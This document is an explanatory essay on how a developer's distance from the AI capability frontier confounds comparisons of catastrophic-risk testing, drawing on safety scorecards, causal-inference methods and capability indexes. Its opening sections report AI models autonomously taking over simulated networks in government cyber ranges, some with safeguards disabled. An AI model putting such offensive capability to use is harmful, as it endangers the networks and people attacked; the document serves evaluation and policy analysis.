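# Distance from the capability frontier as a confounder when AI developers' catastrophic-risk testing is compared

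## What is compared when developers' risk testing is compared

The capability frontier is the level of the most capable AI models, normally the publicly released ones, at a given date. A developer's distance from the frontier is how far its best model is behind the leading one, measured in months or in points on a test. This distance makes it harder to explain why some AI companies test their models for catastrophic risks far more than others do. Companies that test more tend to have closer links to the people who work on those risks, but they have often had stronger models too. A developer with a weaker model may have less reason to test, so the links may not fully explain the difference.

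### What a catastrophic-risk test looks like

A catastrophic-risk test assesses whether a model could materially help cause mass harm, for instance through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. Lists of the relevant dangers differ slightly. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) identifies seven critical areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, and AI research that runs without human control. The UK government's AI Security Institute covers many of the same areas. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes methods ranging from question sets a computer can mark to studies of how much better people do at a task with a model's help.

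One of the institute's tests, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated computer network built to be attacked. The institute gives a model access to the network and instructs it to take over, which requires 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a human would need about 20 hours. Its research paper on the same range, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gives 14 hours for an expert, so both numbers are only rough guides to the difficulty.

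The main score is the average number of steps a model completes over several attempts. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps with a budget of 100 million tokens and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

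The range used in these tests has no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the AI Security Institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. By December 2026 the institute had built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The change within a single year shows how quickly such results go out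 of date, so a developer that wants to know where its models stand has to keep testing them and finding harder tests.

### Frameworks, thresholds, and open and closed models

Several developers tie their tests to a frontier safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework sets risk thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the policy requires more testing or stronger safeguards. Laws can set such thresholds too. As a hypothetical example, a cyber threshold might require a developer to restrict who can use a model once it can complete an attack like The Last Ones without human help.

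According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, five of nine leading developers had published frameworks and four had not. The published frameworks rarely contained quantitative thresholds, so outsiders have little way of knowing what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The institute also observed that the five companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, which suggests that legal requirements as well as conviction can lead a developer to produce a framework.

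Developers also differ in how they release their models. Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download and run. Its developer can do little once people have copies, so testing after release comes too late to prevent misuse of those copies. Mistral, a French developer of open models, came last in the index and told the news agency AFP that the index's framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That may be a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it is a weaker excuse for testing less, since an irreversible release is if anything a reason to test more beforehand. Testing before release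 has also become more pressing because, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, the ability to break into a weakly defended company network autonomously is no longer confined to a few closed models.

### From ties to testing

Safety-community ties are a developer's links, through founders, staff, funders and advisers, to people who work on catastrophic AI risk. Developers with strong ties test more than developers with weak ones, and the inference at issue is that the ties cause this difference. It uses the developers with weak ties as a comparison group, assuming that this group's behaviour shows what the others would have done without their ties.

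Published scorecards supply much of the material for these comparisons. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks, and Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch has assessed what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year and openly aims to make safety practices visible and comparable, and so to put reputational pressure on companies that might otherwise favour profit over safety. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. One part of the index, Risk Assessment, directly concerns testing. It covers the company's own tests for dangerous capabilities, its efforts to draw those capabilities out, trials with human participants, outside review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.

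| Developer | Grade for Risk Assessment | Published safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | D- | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | F | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | No | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | No | No |

The institute grades practices, so any claim about ties is a reader's own inference from those grades. The inference is easy to draw from the index. Its reviewers credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with more substantial records of safety research and of support for outside researchers, which is one sign of strong ties, and the same three companies share the top grade for testing. At the other end, the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and found that Mistral's leaders consistently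 played down the risks.

Ties are harder to grade than this suggests. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was advising xAI on safety in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and xAI still received a D- a year later. Whether one adviser counts as a strong tie depends on the definition, which anyone testing the inference should settle before looking at the grades. The graders have ties to the AI safety community too. Among the reviewers, Stuart Russell directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute chose its reviewers for expertise and the absence of conflicts of interest, and there is no need to suspect favouritism. But companies with strong ties may know better what such reviewers hope to find in a safety report.

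### Tests run, tests published, depth and action

"Testing" in these comparisons can mean how many tests a developer runs, how many it publishes, how thorough they are, or what the developer does about the results. Ties could affect any one of these without affecting the others.

The number of tests a developer publishes is a minimum for the number it ran, because it can withhold results but cannot, short of fabrication, publish a test it never ran. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. According to Fortune, Hendrycks said that the company had run tests for dangerous capabilities but gave no details of the results. A count of published tests that week would have recorded none for xAI, even if Hendrycks was right. xAI published its first model card, the document in which a developer reports on a model's testing, only later, along with its safety framework, as the LessWrong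 post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* recounts. Grok 4 now has a card, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reuses a test from it. The published count for Grok 4 therefore rose after its release, whether or not xAI had run any new tests.

Google and OpenAI had also released models before the accompanying reports, so late publication is not limited to developers with weak ties. A count on release day would have missed some of their tests too. Other results are kept private for security reasons. The AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, but it reports mainly aggregate results, does not set out to compare developers, and withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. A company whose models went through those tests may therefore have little public evidence of them.

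The undercount probably differs between developers, which would distort the comparison. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, and all four have a D- or an F for Risk Assessment. If developers with weak ties are also more secretive, the difference in published tests will exaggerate the difference in tests run. Secrecy is unlikely to explain all the low grades, though, because Z.ai answered the survey and still received an F.

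The depth of testing can matter more than the number of tests. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on The Last Ones with a budget of 10 million tokens. The AI Security Institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview reports that the same model averaged 16 steps with a budget of up to 100 million. A developer that stopped at the smaller budget could truthfully say it had run the test, but would have missed more than a third of the steps the model averaged with the larger one. Some methods are so demanding that developers skip them. In one trial by the AI Security Institute, non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, and those with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions compared with those who had only the internet. None of the nine companies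 in the Future of Life Institute's index had run this type of trial, with human participants, on the flagship model under review.

Developers also differ in how they act on test results. Anthropic at first released Mythos only to a small number of trusted organisations because of what it could do in cyberattacks, NDTV reported. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes work with developers to strengthen safeguards in response to test findings. At xAI, the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breach of a threshold to a decision about release. Developers that test a great deal can also commit themselves to very little in response to the results. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use within the company, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier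 pledges to pause if their models came close to certain danger levels.

Even if the comparison measured testing perfectly, the difference could arise because developers with weak ties to the safety community also had weaker models. When the Future of Life Institute chose companies for its index in April 2026, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten for capability, but the institute kept it because of the company's sustained investment in research. Some months earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to its parent agency, NIST. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the DeepSeek models trailed far behind. A developer whose model completes two of the 32 steps in a simulated attack has less to fear from it than a developer whose model takes over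 the network, and may test less for that reason alone. With a stronger model, it might have tested as much as Anthropic does, even with the same ties to the safety community.

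## How distance from the frontier can distort the comparison

Weak ties and weak models occur together, so analysts have to separate their possible effects on testing. Epidemiologists and economists face the same problem whenever they can't assign treatments at random. They often start with a causal diagram, in which each point is a variable and each arrow is an assumption that one variable affects another. Here the supposed cause is a developer's ties and the outcome is how much it tests. The arrows connecting distance from the frontier to these variables determine whether analysts should adjust for it by comparing only developers about equally far behind the leader.

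### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the diagram has one arrow from the confounder to ties and another to testing. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), a standard textbook, gives the example of firefighters. Physical fitness makes people more likely to work as firefighters and lowers their risk of death, so firefighters may live longer than other people even if the job doesn't improve their health. The two arrows leaving fitness form a back-door path, a connection between cause and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause. Comparing people of equal fitness blocks this path.

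A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Here, ties would affect the mediator, which would in turn affect testing. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, as an example, where gender may have influenced decisions through applicants' choice of department. An analyst who compares men and women only within departments leaves out any influence gender had through that choice.

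A collider is a variable that two other variables both affect. Ties might be one of those two and money the other. The textbook's example is a pair of unrelated diseases, each serious enough to put someone in hospital. Among hospital patients the diseases are negatively related, because either one is enough to explain why a patient was admitted. Looking only at patients creates this relation, and adjusting for a collider has the same effect. If analysts don't adjust for a collider, it creates no bias for them to correct.

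All of these cases could produce the same data on ties, distances and test scores. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl conclude in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (2020) that choosing what to adjust for always requires knowing the causal structure. Here, that means looking at how AI developers came to have both their ties and their models.

Distance from the frontier can confound the comparison if something else affects both a developer's distance and its testing. Money might, since a rich company can buy chips for a strong model and also hire a safety team. Location might too, since American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and those developers also work far from most of the organisations concerned with catastrophic AI risk. Talent may also matter. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that several of the company's founders had earlier worked out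 how a model's performance improves with size and data, and that their team had led the training of GPT-3. The same people brought both a concern about catastrophic risk and the skill to build leading models.

In these examples, the back-door path runs from ties back to money, location or talent, then forward to distance and on to testing. Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for a variable along such a path is enough to block it, even if that variable, like distance here, isn't the common cause. Distance could also be a common cause itself if people who worry about catastrophic risk prefer to work where the strongest models are. Adjusting for distance helps in either case, but it may not be sufficient, because money can also pay for tests directly, and that path doesn't go through distance.

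Anthropic's account of itself also supports treating distance as a mediator. The company says a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on frontier systems, which suggests that concern about risk led it to build stronger models. The same concern apparently also delayed a release. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public, and began deployment once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. Before that deployment, a measure of distance based on released models would have placed Anthropic further behind the frontier than its unreleased model warranted. These are a company's explanations of its own motives, and it also had commercial reasons to build leading models. Still, they make it hard to treat distance as accidental for developers with strong ties.

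### A worked example

In this invented example, ten developers each receive a score from 0 to 10 for catastrophic-risk testing. Four have strong ties and six have weak ties. "Near" means near the capability frontier.

| Position | Strong ties | Weak ties | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 developers, each scoring 8 | 1 developer, scoring 7 | 1.0 |
| Trailing | 1 developer, scoring 4 | 5 developers, each scoring 3 | 1.0 |
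| Mean of all | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

Developers with strong ties score one point higher than developers with weak ties at the same distance from the frontier. The difference in the bottom row is 3.3 points, and someone who looks only at that row will attribute all of it to strong ties. The other 2.3 points arise because three quarters of the developers with strong ties are near the frontier, compared with one sixth of those with weak ties. Being near the frontier adds four points in both groups, and 4 × (3/4 − 1/6) ≈ 2.3.

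Standardisation, one of the methods that Hernán and Robins describe, removes this imbalance by giving both groups the same mix of distances. The analyst takes a group's mean score at each distance, multiplies it by the share of all developers at that distance, and adds the results:

standardised mean = (mean score near × share near) + (mean score trailing × share trailing)

Four of the ten developers are near the frontier and six are behind it. Weighted by these shares, the average is 8 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6 = 5.6 for strong ties and 7 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 = 4.6 for weak ties, an adjusted difference of 1.0. If distance is a confounder and no other back-door path remains open, ties account for less than a third of the raw difference.

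The raw comparison overstates the effect of ties because developers with strong ties tend to have stronger models, and developers with stronger models tend to do more testing. If the developers with strong ties had mostly been behind the frontier, the raw comparison would have understated the effect. Adjusting for distance can therefore raise or lower the estimated effect of ties.

### The need for overlap

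The adjustment depends on two unusual developers, the one with strong ties behind the frontier and the one with weak ties near it. Without them, the three developers with strong ties are all near the frontier and score 8, while the five with weak ties are all behind it and score 3. The raw difference is then 5.0 points, and there is no way to tell how much of it is due to ties and how much to distance. Ties could account for all five points, one point or none, with distance accounting for the rest, and the scores would fit equally well.

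There is no longer any overlap, which means having developers with strong ties and developers with weak ties at the same distance. Hernán and Robins call this condition positivity. The formula for the standardised mean requires the average score of weakly tied developers near the frontier, and that average doesn't exist if there are no such developers. Adding developers wouldn't help if they all followed the same pattern. Statistical software may hide the problem, because many regression programs drop one of two variables that carry the same information without warning the user. A program that dropped distance would report that ties add five points.

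Losing only one of the unusual developers does less damage. If the trailing developer with strong ties is missing, the analyst can still compare scores of 8 and 7 near the frontier. That comparison provides evidence about ties only among leading developers, and it depends entirely on one company's score.

When overlap fails completely, causal inference is possible only by extrapolating with a model, as *Posterior Predictive Treatment Assignment for Estimating Causal Effects with Limited Overlap* (2017) observes of extreme cases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that weakly tied developers 18, 12 and 6 months behind the frontier score 2, 3 and 4. A straight line through these points predicts a score of 5 at the frontier, so if a strongly tied leader scores 8, its ties would seem to add three points. But if developers expand testing sharply once a model approaches a risk threshold, a weakly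 tied developer at the frontier might also score 8, and ties would add nothing. Data from developers at least 6 months behind the frontier cannot show which prediction is right.

### When ties affect distance

Now suppose that ties help developers reach the frontier, and that nothing else distorts the comparison. The figures in the table stay the same, but the full 3.3 points are now the total effect of ties, and the adjusted 1.0 is only the direct effect, the part that doesn't pass through distance. Adjusting for distance removes the other 2.3 points, which ties also caused by helping developers build models that gave them more reason to test.

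More precisely, 1.0 is a controlled direct effect, which *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* defines as the average change in outcome when the exposure changes and everyone's mediator stays at one fixed level. The effect can differ between mediator levels. If the trailing developer with strong ties had scored 3 instead of 4, the direct effect would be one point near the frontier and zero behind it. This pattern is plausible because even a very cautious developer may see little to test for in a weak model.

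Whether to adjust for distance from the frontier depends on the question. Health researchers face the same choice. According to *Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets*, those comparing immigrants with non-immigrants often want the total effect, in which case they shouldn't control for risk factors through which country of birth acts. A funder deciding whether to encourage ties to the safety community would want the total effect of those ties on testing, along with their effect on how capable the models become. Someone worried about what a developer with weak ties will do when it builds a leading model would want the direct effect at the frontier.

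The comparison can reverse if ties hold developers back. With the same invented scores, suppose that ties slow releases, so that one in four developers with strong ties is near the frontier, against three in four of the others. The mean score is then 5 with strong ties and 6 with weak ones, so ties lower testing by a point overall even though they raise it by a point at any given distance from the frontier. A reader of the raw averages might conclude that ties make developers careless, when the developers with strong ties average lower because more of them have less dangerous models to test.

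Adjusting for a mediator brings a further risk, because distance may also be a collider. Suppose that either strong ties or plenty of money is enough to bring a developer to the frontier, that money adds two points to a developer's testing score, and that ties have no direct effect on it. Of four developers, one for each combination of ties and money, three reach the frontier. The two rich ones score 7, and the poor one with strong ties scores 5. The frontier developers with strong ties therefore average 6, while the one with weak ties scores 7. Ties appear to reduce testing by one point only because a developer with weak ties couldn't have reached the frontier without money.

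To estimate a controlled direct effect, the analyst must therefore adjust for common causes of the mediator and the outcome, as well as common causes of the exposure and the outcome. In the example, this means comparing developers that are equally rich as well as equally capable. Otherwise, even the direction of the error is uncertain. If ties held developers back, a strongly tied developer at the frontier would probably be unusually rich, and adjusting for capability alone would exaggerate the effect of ties. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* makes the general point that the size and direction of collider bias can be hard to predict.

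The choice of developers can introduce the same bias even without any adjustment. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* explains that a sample acts like a collider when the exposure and the outcome both affect who enters it. This is likely when a comparison includes only developers that publish test reports. A developer with strong ties may publish regardless of how much testing it has done, while one with weak ties may publish only after unusually extensive testing. The sample would then include only the weakly tied developers that tested most, and the comparison would understate the effect of ties. Including developers that don't publish and counting their tests as zero may instead overstate the effect.

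An analyst can partly address this problem by adjusting for the distance a developer had before it formed its ties. The ties can't have caused that earlier distance, so adjusting for it doesn't remove any of their effect. This works for a company that already had models when it took on safety advisers, but not for Anthropic, whose founders brought their ties with them. Over several years, ties and distance may also affect each other repeatedly, as strong models attract safety researchers and those researchers influence the next model. Hernán and Robins warn that conventional adjustment for a variable affected by earlier treatment can itself create bias. The last part of their book covers methods for such cases, but these require far more observations than the AI industry can supply.

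### Comparing equally capable developers

If distance is mainly a confounder, the natural design is to compare developers whose models are equally capable but whose ties differ. Capability then can't explain any remaining difference in testing. To attribute that difference to ties, the analyst must also assume that the developers are alike in everything else that affects testing, which they rarely are. They may answer to different governments, earn very different revenues, sell to different customers, or differ in whether they release open-weight models. An analyst can try to match on these factors too, but each added factor makes a match less likely, and four yes-or-no factors already produce 16 combinations, more than there are leading developers.

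Developers also have to be matched closely on capability. In the invented example, "near" might include three strongly tied developers level with the leader and a weakly tied one five months behind. Part of the one-point difference between them could still be due to distance. Narrower bands would remove more of the confounding but leave fewer pairs to compare, and a narrow band of real developers may contain only one company.

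"Ties" to the safety community is too vague a description of the cause. Hernán and Robins give the example of a man who dies of a heart attack if he gains 20 kilograms by exercising less, but survives if he gains it by eating more, so the effect of gaining 20 kilograms is not well defined. Similarly, founders who control every release could affect testing quite differently from an outside adviser who can only make recommendations. It would be clearer to ask how much more a developer would test if, from a given date, it let a director from the safety community delay releases.

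Finally, a matched comparison assumes that one developer's ties don't influence another developer's testing. Hernán and Robins call such influence interference and note that it is common where people learn from one another, as AI developers do. If a weakly tied developer adopts tests that a strongly tied one has published, the publisher's ties have increased testing at both companies, and comparing them will miss the shared increase. If it instead decides that the publisher's results make its own tests unnecessary, the difference between them will partly depend on the weakly tied developer having a strongly tied rival.

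#### The same date or the same capability

"Equally capable" can refer to models released at about the same time or to models that reached the same level at different times. On a single date, developers with equally capable models are also equally far from the frontier. Comparing them on one date also holds the legal and scientific environment roughly constant. However, it can leave few equally capable models to compare, because developers with weak ties have often had weaker models at any given moment.

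Comparing models released at different times gives the analyst more pairs of similar capability. A trailing developer's 2026 model may match a leader's 2025 model, for example, and the analyst can compare how each company tested its own. But laws and tests can change in a year, so the later developer may test more because the law now requires it or because good tests have become easier to obtain. It may also have less reason to test, since others have already studied equally capable models and the public may already have access to them.

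These changes work in opposite directions, so a comparison across dates doesn't obviously favour either explanation. Whether to match developers by date or by capability level also depends on why capability should matter. If developers test because of what a model could do, equal capability is the relevant match, whatever the date. If they test because nobody has built anything as strong before, position relative to the frontier matters more, and a leader in 2025 isn't comparable to a follower in 2026 even when their models score the same. The evidence is more convincing when both kinds of comparison give the same result.

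### Following one developer through a catch-up

The other design compares a single developer's testing before and after a release that sharply reduces its distance from the frontier, as DeepSeek-R1 did. The developer's founders, home country and general attitude to risk usually change little in a few months, so they can't explain a sudden change in testing. The design therefore estimates how distance affects testing by a developer with given ties, and it provides only indirect evidence about the ties.

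In the invented scores, a weakly tied developer scores 3, five points below the strongly tied leaders. If that developer reaches the frontier and its score rises to 7, distance explains four of those five points. If its score stays at 3, distance doesn't explain the gap for this developer, and ties become a more likely explanation. But anything else that stayed constant, such as the developer's legal environment or its practice of releasing open weights, might also have kept testing low.

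This reasoning assumes that testing would have stayed the same if the developer had not caught up. But a new law or the spread of better tests could raise the score at the same time. A developer that newly attracts journalists and regulators may also publish tests it used to keep private, which would look like more testing. Tests take time to build, so a low score on release day may reflect delay, while a developer that expected its model to be strong may have expanded testing beforehand. The reasoning also assumes that the developer's ties to the safety community stay constant, but a successful release can bring new staff, investors and advisers, some of them from that community.

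Comparing a developer that catches up with one that stays behind can separate the effect of catching up from changes that affect everyone. Suppose the testing score of the developer that catches up rises from 3 to 6, while the other's rises from 3 to 4. Subtracting the general rise of one point leaves two points as the estimated effect of catching up. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both scores would have changed by the same amount without the catch-up, and that the trailing developer didn't respond to its rival's success. The second assumption is doubtful in an industry where a surprising release can alter everyone's plans.

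Even if the subtraction is fair, an analyst has to judge whether two points is more than ordinary variation. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, review how to do this when a change affects only one or a few units, such as a single company. If one affected unit is observed once, the analyst has to estimate ordinary variation from other units or from earlier periods. An analyst who uses other units must assume that their scores vary in much the same way as the affected unit's would have, and often needs many of them. Using earlier periods typically requires a long record and the assumption that the pattern of variation has been stable. The AI industry has few developers, and most have made only a handful of major releases, so neither source is anywhere near sufficient for a precise estimate.

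Following a developer with strong ties as it falls behind the frontier would also be useful. If it kept testing as much as before, that would suggest that strong ties, or some other lasting trait, can sustain testing without a frontier model. A developer that lost most of its safety staff while its models kept pace would be even more informative, because its ties would change at a constant distance from the frontier.

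### Drawing conclusions from about ten developers

Both designs have only about ten developers to compare. In the invented example, suppose each developer's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The standard error of the adjusted difference is then about 0.8, and a 95 per cent interval around the estimate of 1.0 runs from roughly −0.6 to 2.6. Ties might therefore have no effect, or they might account for most of the raw difference. The estimate also depends heavily on individual scores. If the one weakly tied developer near the frontier had scored 5 instead of 7, the adjusted difference would have been 1.8 instead of 1.0.

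Standard significance tests can make this uncertainty look smaller than it is. Alvarez and colleagues simulated comparisons in which the treatment had no effect, using 100 untreated units and between one and five treated ones. A common test that should raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time did so 84 per cent of the time with one treated unit, 35 per cent with two and 15 per cent with five. The variance of the difference between two averages is

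σ₁²/N₁ + σ₀²/N₀

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of treated and untreated units and σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of their outcomes. With a single treated unit there is no spread from which to estimate σ₁², so the test sets it to zero and ignores the largest source of error. The simulations used well-behaved data, and Alvarez and colleagues stress that the false-alarm rate could be higher elsewhere. They also point out that the number of treated units matters, rather than their share, so four strongly tied developers are few even if they make up 40 per cent of the industry.

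Counting model releases instead of developers doesn't solve the problem. Ten developers with four releases each provide 40 rows of data, but one company's four releases share its ties, its budget and many of its staff. An analyst who treats them as independent will report far more precision than the evidence supports.

Statistical uncertainty matters even though ten companies are nearly the whole industry, because the causal question concerns how much they would have tested with different ties, which nobody can observe. One way to assess that uncertainty is to suppose that luck alone decided which developers at each distance had strong ties. In the invented example, any of the four developers near the frontier could then have been the one with weak ties, and any of the six trailing developers could have been the one with strong ties, which makes 24 possible allocations. In the actual allocation,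 every strongly tied developer outscores every weakly tied developer at the same distance. This is the clearest pattern ten developers arranged in this way could show, but luck would still produce it once in 24 times, or about 4 per cent. Changing the single score of 4 to a 3 raises the figure to 25 per cent. Without the two unusual developers, only one allocation is possible, so the scores provide no evidence about ties.

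## How far behind trailing developers are

Matching developers on distance from the frontier requires measuring that distance, and estimates for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, have ranged from two months to eight. Most of the published figures rely on two measures. The time gap is the number of months between a model's release and the first release of a leading model that scored as high. It identifies the older model that a follower has matched, so it suits comparisons between developers that reached the same level at different times. The score gap, which suits comparisons on a single date, is the difference on one index between a model and the best model available on the same day.

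### Putting models on one scale

Both measures need an index that places all the models on one scale. Developers choose which benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to report, so two models rarely have scores on all the same ones. A score of 50 per cent on a hard benchmark may also reflect more ability than 70 per cent on an easy one. Item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, deals with both problems by estimating test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

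The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) applies the simplest version of the theory, as CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro explains. AI models take the place of students and benchmark tasks the place of exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. One more unit of ability raises the probability to 73 per cent, and a second raises it to 88 per cent.

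Suppose model A scores 73 per cent on an easy benchmark, model B scores 50 per cent on a hard one, and neither has taken the other's test. A third model scored 73 per cent on the easy benchmark and 27 per cent on the hard one. If the tasks within each benchmark are equally difficult, the third model's results show that the hard benchmark is two units harder than the easy one. Model A then has the same ability as the third model, and model B's ability is one unit higher, despite its lower percentage. With real data, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so whoever builds the index has to choose a zero point, and can also choose the size of the units.

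On CAISI's scale, a 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. This calculation treats ability as a single quantity, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets one score, which may misrepresent both abilities.

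The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for general capability that the research institute Epoch AI estimates from models' results on many benchmarks. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch also calculates an uncertainty interval for each model's score using the bootstrap, which repeatedly refits the index to random samples of the benchmark results in which the same result can appear more than once.

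### Working out the gaps for one model

The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026. K2.6 scores 151.6 in the table Epoch published in May. The first model to pass that level was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so K2.6's time gap was five months. The best model available on the day K2.6 was released was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.7, so the score gap was six points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4, which widened the score gap to almost eight points.

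These scores are much less certain than their decimals suggest. The interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, for Gemini 3 Pro from 150.8 to 161.4, and for GPT-5.4 Pro from 155.1 to 165.4. The overlap between these intervals doesn't show that the models may be equally good, because some errors raise or lower every score together without changing the differences. Epoch therefore compares two models within each bootstrap sample and counts how often each scores higher.

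A small change in score can also make the time gap jump. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026, and it scored 149.94. GPT-5 had reached 150.00 eight months earlier, so GLM-5.1 has a time gap of eight months. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5. The first leading model to match it would then have been Gemini 3 Pro, and its time gap would have been less than five months. The interval for GLM-5.1 is almost ten points wide, so a difference of a tenth of a point could easily be due to chance. The score gap doesn't jump in this way, but a reader needs to know how fast the frontier is moving to judge whether six points is a lot.

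Epoch reduces the effect of single releases by averaging over time. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time wasn't significantly better. An open model counted as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the bootstrap samples. The average lag was four months, or six when Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 7 to 11.

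A lag of six months fits the 8-point score gap better than a lag of four. The frontier rose by 9.4 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 1.1 points a month, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. Epoch likens the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which also came out eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up even if it has only a 5 per cent chance of being the better one. That rule is reasonable for estimating how soon an open model might plausibly have caught up, but it is a poor basis for calling two developers equally capable.

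### The published estimates

In 2024, before the ECI existed, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about a year behind closed ones. Its first estimate using the ECI, published in October 2025, was an average lag of three months, or about 7 ECI points. The drop may be due as much to the new method as to open-weight developers catching up faster, so it would be risky to read it as a trend.

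Two government institutes have made their own estimates. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the leading American models on tasks from five domains. The AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber capabilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and reports internal tests of open models from 2025. Epoch AI has since built a cyber-only version of its index. Its *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its work, includes the result for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

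| Source and date | Models found to trail | Capability | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight model at each date, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months, 7 points |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model at each date, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule), 8 points |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains together | 8 months |
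| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

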